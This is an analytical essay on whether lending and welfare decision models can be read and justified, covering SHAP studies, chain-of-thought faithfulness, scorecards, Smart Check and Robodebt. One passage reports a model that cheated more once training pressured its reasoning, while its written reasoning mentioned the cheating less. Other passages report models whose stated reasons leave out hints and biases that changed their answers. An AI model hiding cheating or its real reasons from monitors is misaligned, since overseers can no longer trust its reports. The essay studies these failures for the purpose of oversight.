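Researchers can also test understanding by asking people what would change a result. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 340 participants saw a model's weights, a decision tree or both, in tasks about the quality of wine and whether mushrooms were edible. They had to predict the model's answer and work out what change would produce a different one. The researchers used the results to evaluate a computer simulation of human reasoning, which assumes that people balance their chance of being right against the time they spend. A busy caseworker may make a similar trade-off by looking only at the largest number on a points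 table instead of adding up the points.

### Coefficients, plots and stories

Evite and colleagues interviewed finance professionals, who put accuracy and legal compliance first, but how easy a system was to understand also helped determine whether people used it. One interviewee said that "if I cannot communicate what I'm doing", then "no one will consume it".

This interviewee worked at a bank, where he had helped build a model that selected customers for pre-approved credit. It used unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app or used a cash machine. He showed the business team plots of the SHAP values, but they couldn't follow them because they were "so used to the regression coefficients". So he sorted the features by hand into those whose effect rose steadily, those whose effect fell and those with a more complex pattern, which matched how the team already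 thought. The bank went on to use the model, and its credit card customer base grew by 40%.

Not everyone finds regression coefficients easy to read, so familiarity may have mattered as much as simplicity. A board that has seen points tables for years could find new curves confusing, even if the curves were just as readable in principle. The growth in customers shows that the bank used the model, but not that the business team could have found a fault in it.

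Other interviewees also found that SHAP values were unintuitive for users. Evite and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which SHAP explanations increased finance managers' trust. Both findings can be true, because people can trust an explanation they don't understand.

The interviews are a weak guide to what non-technical managers need. Evite and colleagues classified only two of the 20 interviewees as non-technical managers, and all 20 had worked directly with AI for at least six months. The researchers recruited them through their own network, social media and referrals. Most worked in Europe, and 15 were men. The interviewees described their own experiences, which nobody checked, and the researchers didn't test their judgement.

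*Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn SHAP values into short stories about why a black box had predicted a particular house price, or what would happen if some details changed. Each story gave the prediction, identified the features that had influenced it and drew a conclusion, with SHAP plots alongside. Non-experts then rated the stories and ordinary SHAP plots on five-point scales, returning 379 valid questionnaires.

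76.1% of respondents agreed that stories about why the model had made a prediction were easy to understand, compared with 66.0% for the plots alone. For stories about changed details, the figures were 74.3% and 66.5%. Average ratings were closer, at about 3.9 for the stories and 3.7 for the plots. Respondents also thought the stories were more coherent and closer to common sense.

These ratings measure how well people thought they understood. Chao and colleagues did not ask respondents to predict the model's output or find a mistake in it, so a fluent story could score well while explaining little. For example, a refused applicant would learn nothing from the end of one story, where the language model wrote that the analysis "resolves your doubt" because it revealed how the prediction had emerged from "conflicting feature influences".

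### Defending a decision

None of these studies tested whether people could defend a decision. The participants who priced apartments or predicted bicycle rentals did not have to justify their estimates to anyone. According to the survey, user studies typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust a model, or how much they say they understand and trust it.

Bell and colleagues' question about the most important feature came closest to testing whether people can defend a refusal, since doing so requires giving the right reason. But a caseworker also has to answer follow-up questions, such as why the bank counts a new job against people, and should admit it when the refusal was a mistake.

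Researchers could test this by giving caseworkers a set of refusals, some of them wrong. Half would have the scorecard, and the other half would have a black box with post-hoc explanations. Someone playing the ombudsman would question each caseworker. Independent judges would then check whether the caseworkers' reasons matched what the model had calculated, and whether they had defended any refusals they should have reversed.

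*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) offers a useful way to choose the cases. It describes experiments on models that first identify concepts people can recognise and then use them to reach an answer. In one experiment, participants judge whether ten items are fraudulent or legitimate. The model is right only 80% of the time, so participants see some of its mistakes, and they can't always immediately check whether an answer is correct. The researchers compare them with people who see only the model's answers and people who have no model.

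Without such a test, the main reason to expect managers to defend a readable model better is that they can check their reasons against its calculation. But a manager who reads a points table as carelessly as some people read Bell and colleagues' decision trees may confidently give the ombudsman the wrong reason.

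## Can decisions made with large language models be made readable?

A manager who defends a points table can check her reasons against its calculation. Checking them is much harder if the bank gives the whole loan file to a large language model and asks whether to lend. Such a model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions about almost any kind of document.

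The loan scorecard allows only 16 combinations, so a director can list every decision it could produce. Nobody could make such a list for a language model that reads letters, payslips and bank statements, because applicants can describe the same facts in countless ways and the wording may affect the model's answer. The model's calculation is also too large to follow, since some of the models in the tests below have more than 600 billion weights and a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

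A language model can also give its decision and its reasons together, in English that managers can understand, whereas LIME and SHAP need a separate program and produce numbers. But the reasons it gives may leave out something that changed the decision.

### How often written reasons leave something out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often this reasoning mentions something that changed the answer. Twelve models with public weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

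The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. According to another language model acting as judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% for hints about an earlier answer. This could matter for appeals. If a bank asks a language model to review a refusal and the file shows the first decision, that decision might influence the review without appearing in the reasons.

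Applicants would probably see even less, because organisations often show people only the final answer. In a rougher keyword search, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same responses gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had earlier found 39% with less explicit hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that searching for words can mislead because a text may mention a hint that had no influence. The paper tested only small and medium-sized models, but its objection is good. A short account of a decision always leaves something out, and an omission matters more if it would have changed how people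 judged the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for omissions of this kind in lending. They gave seven language models 2,500 invented loan applications in pairs of versions that differed in one respect. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Both explanations cited the same debt-to-income ratio, as too serious a concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

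A single pair could be a fluke, so the researchers compared the flips in each direction:

effect = (A − B) / n

A is the number of applications that the model approved only in the first version, B the number it approved only in the second, and n the number of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, so about 92 more decisions flipped in their favour than against them. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

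Two of the models also approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, usually without giving formality as a reason. A scorecard with no item for tone can't add this kind of unstated preference. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that some edits may have changed more than they intended, and that an unmentioned factor isn't necessarily unfair.

Hiring tests produced similar results. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender was changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was not highly correlated with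 bias in the answers. An auditor who finds nothing objectionable in the stated reasons therefore can't conclude that the decisions are fair.

A bank could make this problem worse by training the model not to write objectionable reasons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small experimental model whose training had put pressure on its written reasoning. Words associated with cheating on its tasks became 61% less common, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

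Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

### Extracting facts for a scorecard

A bank can avoid relying on these reasons by giving the language model a smaller job. The model finds the facts in the documents, and the scorecard makes the decision. Suppose an applicant sends 40 pages of documents. The language model fills in the scorecard and cites a passage for each answer:

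| Scorecard item | Answer | Supporting passage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the last year | Yes | Page 3, credit report: "March instalment not received" | +2 |
| Repayments above 40% of income | No | Page 9, payslip: £2,600 a month; page 14, loan statement: £910 a month | 0 |
| Under a year in current job | Yes | Page 21, employer's letter: "in her present role since June" | +1 |
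| Account older than five years | Yes | Page 30, bank letter: "customer since 2017" | −1 |

The total is 2, so the bank would refuse the applicant. But a caseworker first opens page 3 and sees that the missed instalment was on a loan to the applicant's brother, which she had only guaranteed. The caseworker changes the answer to "no", the score falls to 0, and the applicant gets the loan.

The caseworker needed no technical knowledge to find this mistake. If the language model had made the whole decision, she might not have known that page 3 mattered. Ordinary software can also check that each quotation appears in the file, which catches invented ones.

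Omissions are much harder to catch. Suppose page 17 shows that the applicant also pays £180 a month to a second lender. Her repayments are then £1,090, or 41.9% of her income, and she should get another point. The two cited passages are accurate and give 35%, so a caseworker who checks only those pages will confirm a wrong answer. A passage that shows something happened usually can't show that nothing else did, so somebody may have to read the whole file to check an answer of "no".

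Other mistakes come from unclear instructions. It is unclear from the employer's letter whether the applicant joined the company in June or already worked there and was promoted. Someone has to decide whether a promotion counts as a new job and tell the language model. These instructions are part of the lending policy, so the auditor should read them along with the scorecard.

Biases can also reappear at this stage. If an applicant writes that she "may have been a bit late in March", the language model might count this as a missed payment more often when the rest of her letter is informal. An auditor can test for this with the method of Arcuschin and colleagues, by changing the letter's tone or the applicant's name while keeping the facts the same. This is easier than testing a whole decision, because the four answers should not change.

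If the language model answers each item correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right in 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of files. About one file in 13 would contain a mistake, although many of these mistakes wouldn't change the decision. The error rate depends on the documents, so a bank should measure it by having staff read a random sample of files in full, preferably before they see the model's answers.

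*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* warns that even a carefully designed extraction process can systematically miss relevant language, and that nobody can detect this by inspecting the model that uses the extracted facts. A bank with a flawless scorecard could still refuse the wrong people if the extraction process missed relevant information about them.

### Building the scorecard with a language model

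A language model can also help design the scorecard by suggesting items to include. It might go through loan officers' notes on past borrowers and propose an item for people who recently returned from caring for a relative. Analysts would test the item on new borrowers before adding it.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to suggest, from 30 applications, details that might affect decisions. They then ran statistical tests on up to 2,500 applications to determine which of those details did. Suggestions could be wrong without spoiling the results, because each had to pass a test.

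The advantage for a manager is that she can read the finished scorecard in full, and the language model plays no part in individual decisions. But the model may fail to suggest the most important item, and it may suggest one that predicts well for a bad reason, such as a hobby that mainly reveals an applicant's sex. The directors still have to decide which items to allow. If the items come from letters or other free text, the bank also has to extract them for each new applicant, with all the problems described above.

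### Checking the facts with probabilities

A scorecard treats every extracted fact as certain. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* proposes putting a Bayesian network, instead of a scorecard, between the language model and the decision. The network is a diagram of facts joined by arrows, with probabilities that describe how the facts depend on one another. Experts and legal authorities decide what goes into it.

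The paper's example is a claim for benefits. The language model classifies the claimant as unemployed with high confidence, but it also finds weak signs of regular income. The network links employment to income, so it flags this combination as unlikely. The language model then reassesses only the evidence of income, such as bank statements and freelance contracts, and classifies the claimant as having no regular income. The network calculates an 87% probability that the claimant is eligible, and records the evidence and probability for each condition. A claimant who disagrees can challenge one condition, such as her contribution record.

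The network should also treat what the language model reports as evidence, not as fact. Suppose that 10% of applicants with a certain kind of file have missed a payment, so the odds are 1 to 9. The language model reports a missed payment, and past checks show that it does so four times as often for people who missed one as for people who didn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four:

(1/9) × 4 = 4/9

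This is a probability of about 31%, which would justify asking the applicant but not adding two points to her score. Finding the right multiplier is the hard part. According to the paper, how to derive one from the probabilities that a language model assigns to words is an open problem. A bank could estimate the multiplier from files with known answers, as in this example, but would need enough of these files for each item.

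The same calculation can work against people with unusual lives, because the network will rate a true report as unlikely if it doesn't fit the usual pattern. The paper also acknowledges that a badly designed network can produce records that look consistent but are wrong, and that people may trust them more because they look orderly. It presents the framework as a research proposal with an invented example, so we don't yet know how often the framework would catch real errors or how much it would cost to run.

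### Looking inside the network

Other researchers try to read the language model itself by working out what the numbers inside its neural network represent and how they produce its answers. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

Karvonen and Marks used it to reduce bias in hiring. They gave open models texts about people of different races and genders and recorded the networks' internal numbers. The average difference between two groups gave them a direction associated with race or gender. They then edited the internal numbers while the model considered each candidate. In a simplified form, for one direction, the edit is

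v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of internal numbers at some point in the network, u is the direction (with length 1), and v·u measures how far v lies along u. The target b is halfway between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, the edit moves every candidate to 2, which leaves the network with much less to distinguish the groups by.

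Before the edit, Mistral Small invited Black candidates to interview 11 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumés. Afterward, the differences were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5 across all the models and settings tested. The edit worked even when the only clue to a candidate's race was the name of a college. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small) and 3.7 points (one of the Gemma models).

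A bank could use this method only if it had access to the network's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. The method also removes only the influences that somebody looks for, and it doesn't tell a candidate why she was rejected.

Banks have started to experiment with such methods. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024) made an early case for them in financial services. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), by two analysts at Barclays, applied them to financial tasks but said that they were not yet widely adopted. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, October 2026) reported that the bank had a research system that monitors the internals of AI agents and raises an alert if they are about to do something risky. Such an alert could help a bank stop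 a harmful action, but it doesn't give a reason for refusing a loan.

A full account of how a large model reaches its decisions still seems far off. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks, but has shifted over the past year towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

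Researchers can also make a network easier to study by training it with most of its connections removed, so that fewer parts contribute to each answer. Such a network tends to be less capable for its size, and tracing its answers still takes a specialist.

### What a manager can check

These approaches differ most in how much a manager without technical training can check for herself:

| Approach | What she can check | What she needs specialists to check |
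|---|---|---|
| Language model decides and gives reasons | Whether the reasons sound sensible | Whether something else changed the decision |
| Language model extracts facts for a scorecard | The cited passages, points and threshold | How often the language model misses or misreads something |
| Language model suggests scorecard items | The whole scorecard | Whether the items predict default |
| Bayesian network checks the facts | The conditions and the evidence for each | The probabilities and the links between facts |
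| Researchers read the network's internals | Very little | Nearly everything |

If the manager has to answer an ombudsman, extraction with a scorecard is probably the most useful method, because she can point to a passage and a number of points for each reason she gives. She should also know the extraction error rate from the sample of files that staff read in full. Otherwise she may defend a refusal by citing four accurate passages without realising that the model could have missed the decisive one.

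### The case for testing and logs

Some people think readability is the wrong goal for these systems. In *Continuous verification holds key to keeping AI on track*, Leebaert (2026) argues that testing AI decision by decision will help people trust its judgement. On this view, a bank should test how well the language model decides and keep a complete record of what it does. Reducing every file to four items throws away information and may make decisions worse.

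The bias studies give this view some support. Arcuschin and colleagues found influences that the written reasons had left out. They did this only by changing the applications and comparing the decisions, without needing to understand the model's weights. To check their method, they instructed a model to favour or penalise certain details without saying so. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases.

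But tests can give false reassurance. When Karvonen and Marks used the simple hiring tests common in earlier research, Mistral Small showed a racial difference of about 2 points. The difference rose to 11 points when they added ordinary details about the company, even though the prompt still included instructions not to discriminate. A bank that had run only the simple test would have approved the model. Testers also miss any influence they don't think to test for.

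Test results are also averages. An applicant who knows that a model favours formal letters by 4 points still can't tell whether she was refused a loan because her letter was informal. To find out, a reviewer would have to rerun her application in a more formal style with the same model and instructions, which is possible only if the bank has kept them. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record called "decision–action lineage", which follows each case from the source data through the system's inference and recommendation to the decision, the action and its effects. With such a record, a reviewer could repeat the decision and change one detail at a time.

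A log can show that the bank gave the language model 40 pages and received a refusal, but an ombudsman will still want to know what in those pages justified the refusal. For a loan, the bank can usually answer by listing the few facts that should count and checking them. Testing and logs matter more when nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand, such as when an AI agent investigates suspected fraud across several systems. The new US guidance on bank models doesn't cover such agents, so banks must decide for themselves how much testing is enough.

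## Why can a transparent model still be hard to justify?

A bank that publishes its loan scorecard, threshold and test results has a transparent model. A refused applicant can add up her own points and see what would have got her the loan. But she can still ask why a new job should count against anyone, and what entitles the bank to use that to refuse her. The scorecard doesn't contain the answer to either question. She is asking for an institutional justification, meaning the reasons, authority and procedure by which an organisation defends using a model and acting on its output.

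### When a readable rule is not a good reason

Suppose a learning program finds that people who apply for loans after midnight default more often, and the bank adds a fifth item to its card: "Applied between midnight and 5 a.m., +1". Anyone can follow this rule, but most people would struggle to explain what the hour has to do with repaying a loan.

People may be able to read a transparent model's rules but not see why the patterns behind them should hold. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls such a model nonintuitive, and calls a model inscrutable if people can't work out its rules. Publishing the formula lets people see the rules but doesn't explain the patterns behind them, so Selbst and Barocas also want records of how the developers built the model and why they made their choices.

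Even a good explanation of the pattern may not justify the rule. The bank might learn that people who apply at night are often in financial trouble, which would explain the extra point. But a nurse who applies after a late shift would get the point too. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses a distinction from philosophy between a motivating reason, which is what moved somebody to act, and a normative reason, which justifies the act. The nurse can learn from the midnight item why the bank refused her, but not why it was right to refuse her.

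Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, published algorithm that ranks patients for organ transplants. It weighs all the right factors sensibly but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less. In another of their examples, a hospital uses a model to predict when patients will die. Explaining the calculation to a patient would not settle whether the hospital should have told her the prediction.

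### Shared principles and legitimate authority

Public bodies face a stricter standard: they must justify their decisions by shared principles, because people can't choose another provider. Huang and Grote quote the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argued in 2018 that rules and decisions must not depend on "controversial propositions which citizens might reasonably reject". Philosophers call this standard public reason. A benefits agency could not meet it by saying that it checks unmarried mothers more often because they ought to be married, since many citizens bound by its rules reject that view of marriage.

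This standard rules out some bad reasons but leaves many disputes open. The bank director who wants to protect carers and the one who wants to use any factor that predicts default can both appeal to widely shared principles, so public reason doesn't settle their disagreement.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argued in 2024 that those who use computer systems to exercise power over others must do so legitimately and with proper authority, and that members of the community must be able to tell whether they do. Good reasons don't supply that authority. A neighbour who could predict welfare fraud perfectly, for example, would still have no right to stop anybody's benefits. In his view, an agency also owes an explanation to the whole political community, including people the model never assesses.

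Huang and Grote distinguish justifying a model from contesting one of its decisions. The organisation has to justify using the model for everyone it might affect, whereas someone contesting a decision has to find the error in her own case. A model may treat groups equally overall and still discriminate against a particular person, or it may harm a group unjustly without harming everyone in it. The bank could therefore win every appeal about its arithmetic and still not have justified its use of the scorecard.

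Most people can't check whether a model is reliable because doing so takes statistical expertise. Huang and Grote propose a division of labour like the one in science. Experts would test and document the model, and the public would be entitled to assurance that this work had been done to proper standards. The moral side of the justification is harder to delegate, because a statistician can tell the bank how many carers it will refuse but has no special authority to say how many refusals are acceptable.

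### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took unusual care to justify Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications that it began designing in 2019. The model was meant to take over the first screening from caseworkers, who look for irregularities and can send an application to investigators. Investigators may then request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding problems in a larger share of cases, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

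The city gave the model to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center carries their joint article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the methods and figures.

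Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the additive model with one curve per feature. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. Fifteen curves are hard to take in at once, but the journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score her.

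The threshold was easy to read but hard to interpret. A score of 0.56 looks like a better-than-even chance that an application needs investigating. But the city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of its training cases carried the label "investigation worthy". In normal practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real ones deserve investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. The real odds at the threshold are then

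(0.56 / 0.44) × (7 / 93) = 0.096

This is a probability of about 9%. The true figure may differ because caseworkers may have missed some cases and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. But Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low.

The city then had to decide what fair treatment meant. Here is how its first model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

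| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flagged who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those not needing investigation whom it flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on everyone else by the other three. The measures conflict because the groups differ in how many applicants needed investigating. The figures imply that this was about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the others. The city made a moral choice when it chose the third measure, and explained that it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

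To close the gap, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the rest, and they did the opposite among people who had not needed it. The model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the second measure grew, and parents fared worse than before.

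In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports more favorably that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that the bias results were inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so its account is easier to check, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

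### What the benefit recipients objected to

In late 2021 the Smart Check team presented the model to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives who advised the city. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. Because the model was readable, members could object to particular inputs, such as year of birth, and the city removed age from the model.

The council had two other objections that changing the model's inputs could not resolve. It thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it complained about a lack of democratic control. The city went ahead anyway. Its elected councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their approval.

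The pilot's failure doesn't prove that the Participation Council was right about proportionality. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, and a better model might have spared many applicants a pointless investigation. But even a successful pilot would not have resolved the council's objection, because its members wanted a say in whether the city should screen people this way.

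Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the idea was wrong from the start. He questioned whether a city may use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do. He also warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a biased algorithm. By the time the pilot ended, the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

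A public body could publish every curve in its model and still not know whether it was legally allowed to use it. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes a disagreement among Dutch lawyers about whether a public body may profile people without a law that specifically allows it. In March 2024 the state's lawyers advised that choosing someone for extra checks because of a profile probably counts as an automated decision, which the GDPR generally forbids without such a law. No sector had one. The data protection authority replied in October that agencies need no special law if they meet five conditions, including regular checks for discrimination and meaningful human involvement. Çapkurt finds this advice questionable, partly because European human rights law imposes further requirements.

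### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, relied on a far simpler calculation than Smart Check. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme often filled the gap by averaging:

assumed income per fortnight = annual income / 26

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. She truthfully reports no income while claiming, so she is entitled to the full $500 each time.

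Her annual income is $26,000, so the formula counts $1,000 of income in every fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have been $500 − 0.5 × $800 = $100. The scheme would calculate that the government had overpaid her by $400 in each of 13 fortnights and demand $5,200 that she did not owe.

Anyone who knows the rule can redo this sum, and one example is enough to show the fault. Averaging works for people with steady earnings but gives wrong results for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of a year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and inconsistent with the legal rules for calculating income.

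The scheme still ran from July 2015 to November 2019. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Mortgage Business reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while the Albanese Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. The Federal Court found the method unlawful in 2019, SBS reports, and the commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

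Officials needed to ask whether the law allowed the formula, not to have it explained better, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes thought it remarkable how little interest anyone had shown in that question. The scheme also covered debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who wanted to disprove one might have had to find payslips from five years earlier. Under Huang and Grote's division of the burden, the government should have shown that its method was sound before asking anyone to prove it wrong.

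### Can reliability justify a model that nobody can read?

Robodebt was readable but unreliable. Some philosophers defend using reliable models that nobody can read. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their arguments and then replies to them.

Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has no reason to hold models to a higher standard than treatments, which doctors often use without knowing why they work. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can read it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol. Scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

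Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in trusting a model's chemotherapy dose if the process behind it mostly gives trustworthy results. Their idea of reliability includes not only test scores but also whether developers specify, code and maintain the model properly, and whether its outputs make sense to experts. A program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would fail this standard even if it scored well, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

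These arguments are strong when everyone agrees on the goal and someone has measured it. A trial of a painkiller, for example, measures pain relief, which is what patients want. The loan scorecard's test results measure default, but the applicant and the bank may disagree about whether predicting default is a good enough reason to penalise people for changing jobs, and a better track record would not settle that disagreement.

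Babic and colleagues accept this point. They think people can trust a model they don't understand only if it is both reliable and justifiable, and suggest that a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They also praise simple models where developers can build them. But their sports car example supports readability more than they acknowledge. Anyone reading the transplant algorithm would notice at once that it used the patient's car. If the algorithm were a black box, an auditor would find the penalty only if they thought to compare patients by the colour and type of car they drove.

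Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people decide how to use it. He describes an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, helped by an AI that was right 86% of the time. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the AI's was different. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an 85% accurate model did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

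These results show that an organisation should test its staff and model together. They don't show that a readable model would have solved the problem. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a formula were sometimes less likely to notice its mistakes than people who couldn't. Buijsman himself says that current explanations of AI systems typically don't give decision-makers what they need.

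Buijsman therefore proposes giving opaque models a smaller role, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. Such a model might search an applicant's documents for evidence, while a caseworker decides on grounds she can state. Smart Check shows how hard it can be to keep a model's role small. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, says that the model only advised, and that three different employees would check, investigate and decide each flagged case. But even an applicant who eventually got her benefits might first have had to explain her bank statements to an investigator.

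### Do algorithms face a stricter standard than people?

Before the pilot, Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to these caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

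Philosophers disagree about whether such a double standard is fair, and Ross (2022) summarises the two sides in *AI and the expert*. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed rules would require more transparency from AI than we normally require from people, and more than we need. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that there may be a double standard, but that the higher standard is appropriate for AI.

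One reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a person is that its mistakes can affect more people. Suppose 50 caseworkers each handle 200 loan applications a year. If one of them distrusts people who have just changed jobs, 200 applicants may suffer. A mistaken point on a shared scorecard affects all 10,000 applications, and anyone who reapplies will face the same scorecard. However, the bank can correct the scorecard in an afternoon, while it may never discover the caseworker's prejudice.

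People can also answer questions, though the reasons they give may not be their real ones. Babic and colleagues compare this with appeals in US federal courts, where appeal judges ask whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. An ombudsman could review a bank's decision the same way, whether the bank used a scorecard or a caseworker's judgement. But if the bank used a black box, it would still have to show that the model's output was consistent with the reasons the bank gave.

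Ross thinks opaque models should be compared with experts rather than with ordinary human judgement. We rely on doctors and engineers whose reasoning we can't follow, and this is often the responsible thing to do. If we can have similar grounds for trusting an opaque model, Ross argues, it may be ethical to use it. But a doctor has qualifications, can lose her licence, and works with colleagues who understand her reasoning well enough to challenge it. An opaque model would need equivalent safeguards, and a vendor's secret model may have none.

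The double standard is hardest to defend when an organisation uses it to avoid examining what it already does. The bank should give the same test cases to caseworkers working alone and to caseworkers using the scorecard, and require both groups to explain their decisions. If the scorecard is biased but caseworkers alone are worse, rejecting it leaves applicants worse off. If both are bad, the bank should change how it lends.

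### A decision record for the loan scorecard

Organisations sometimes publish a model card, a short document about a model. Huang and Grote recommend using it to describe the model's performance and the value judgements in its design. A justification also has to cover the organisation using the model. For a lending model, the bank should state what the model is for and what law permits it. It should explain why it chose the target variable and the threshold. The choice of threshold depends on how the bank weighs defaults against repaid loans. The bank should also list the alternatives it rejected, report test results that count against the model, name someone who can suspend it, and tell people how to appeal.

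The list of alternatives should include solving a different problem. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If the city had been required to answer in writing, it might still have chosen Smart Check, but it would have had to explain why catching incorrect applications mattered more than finding these people.

The bank's record might look like this, with invented test results:

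| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
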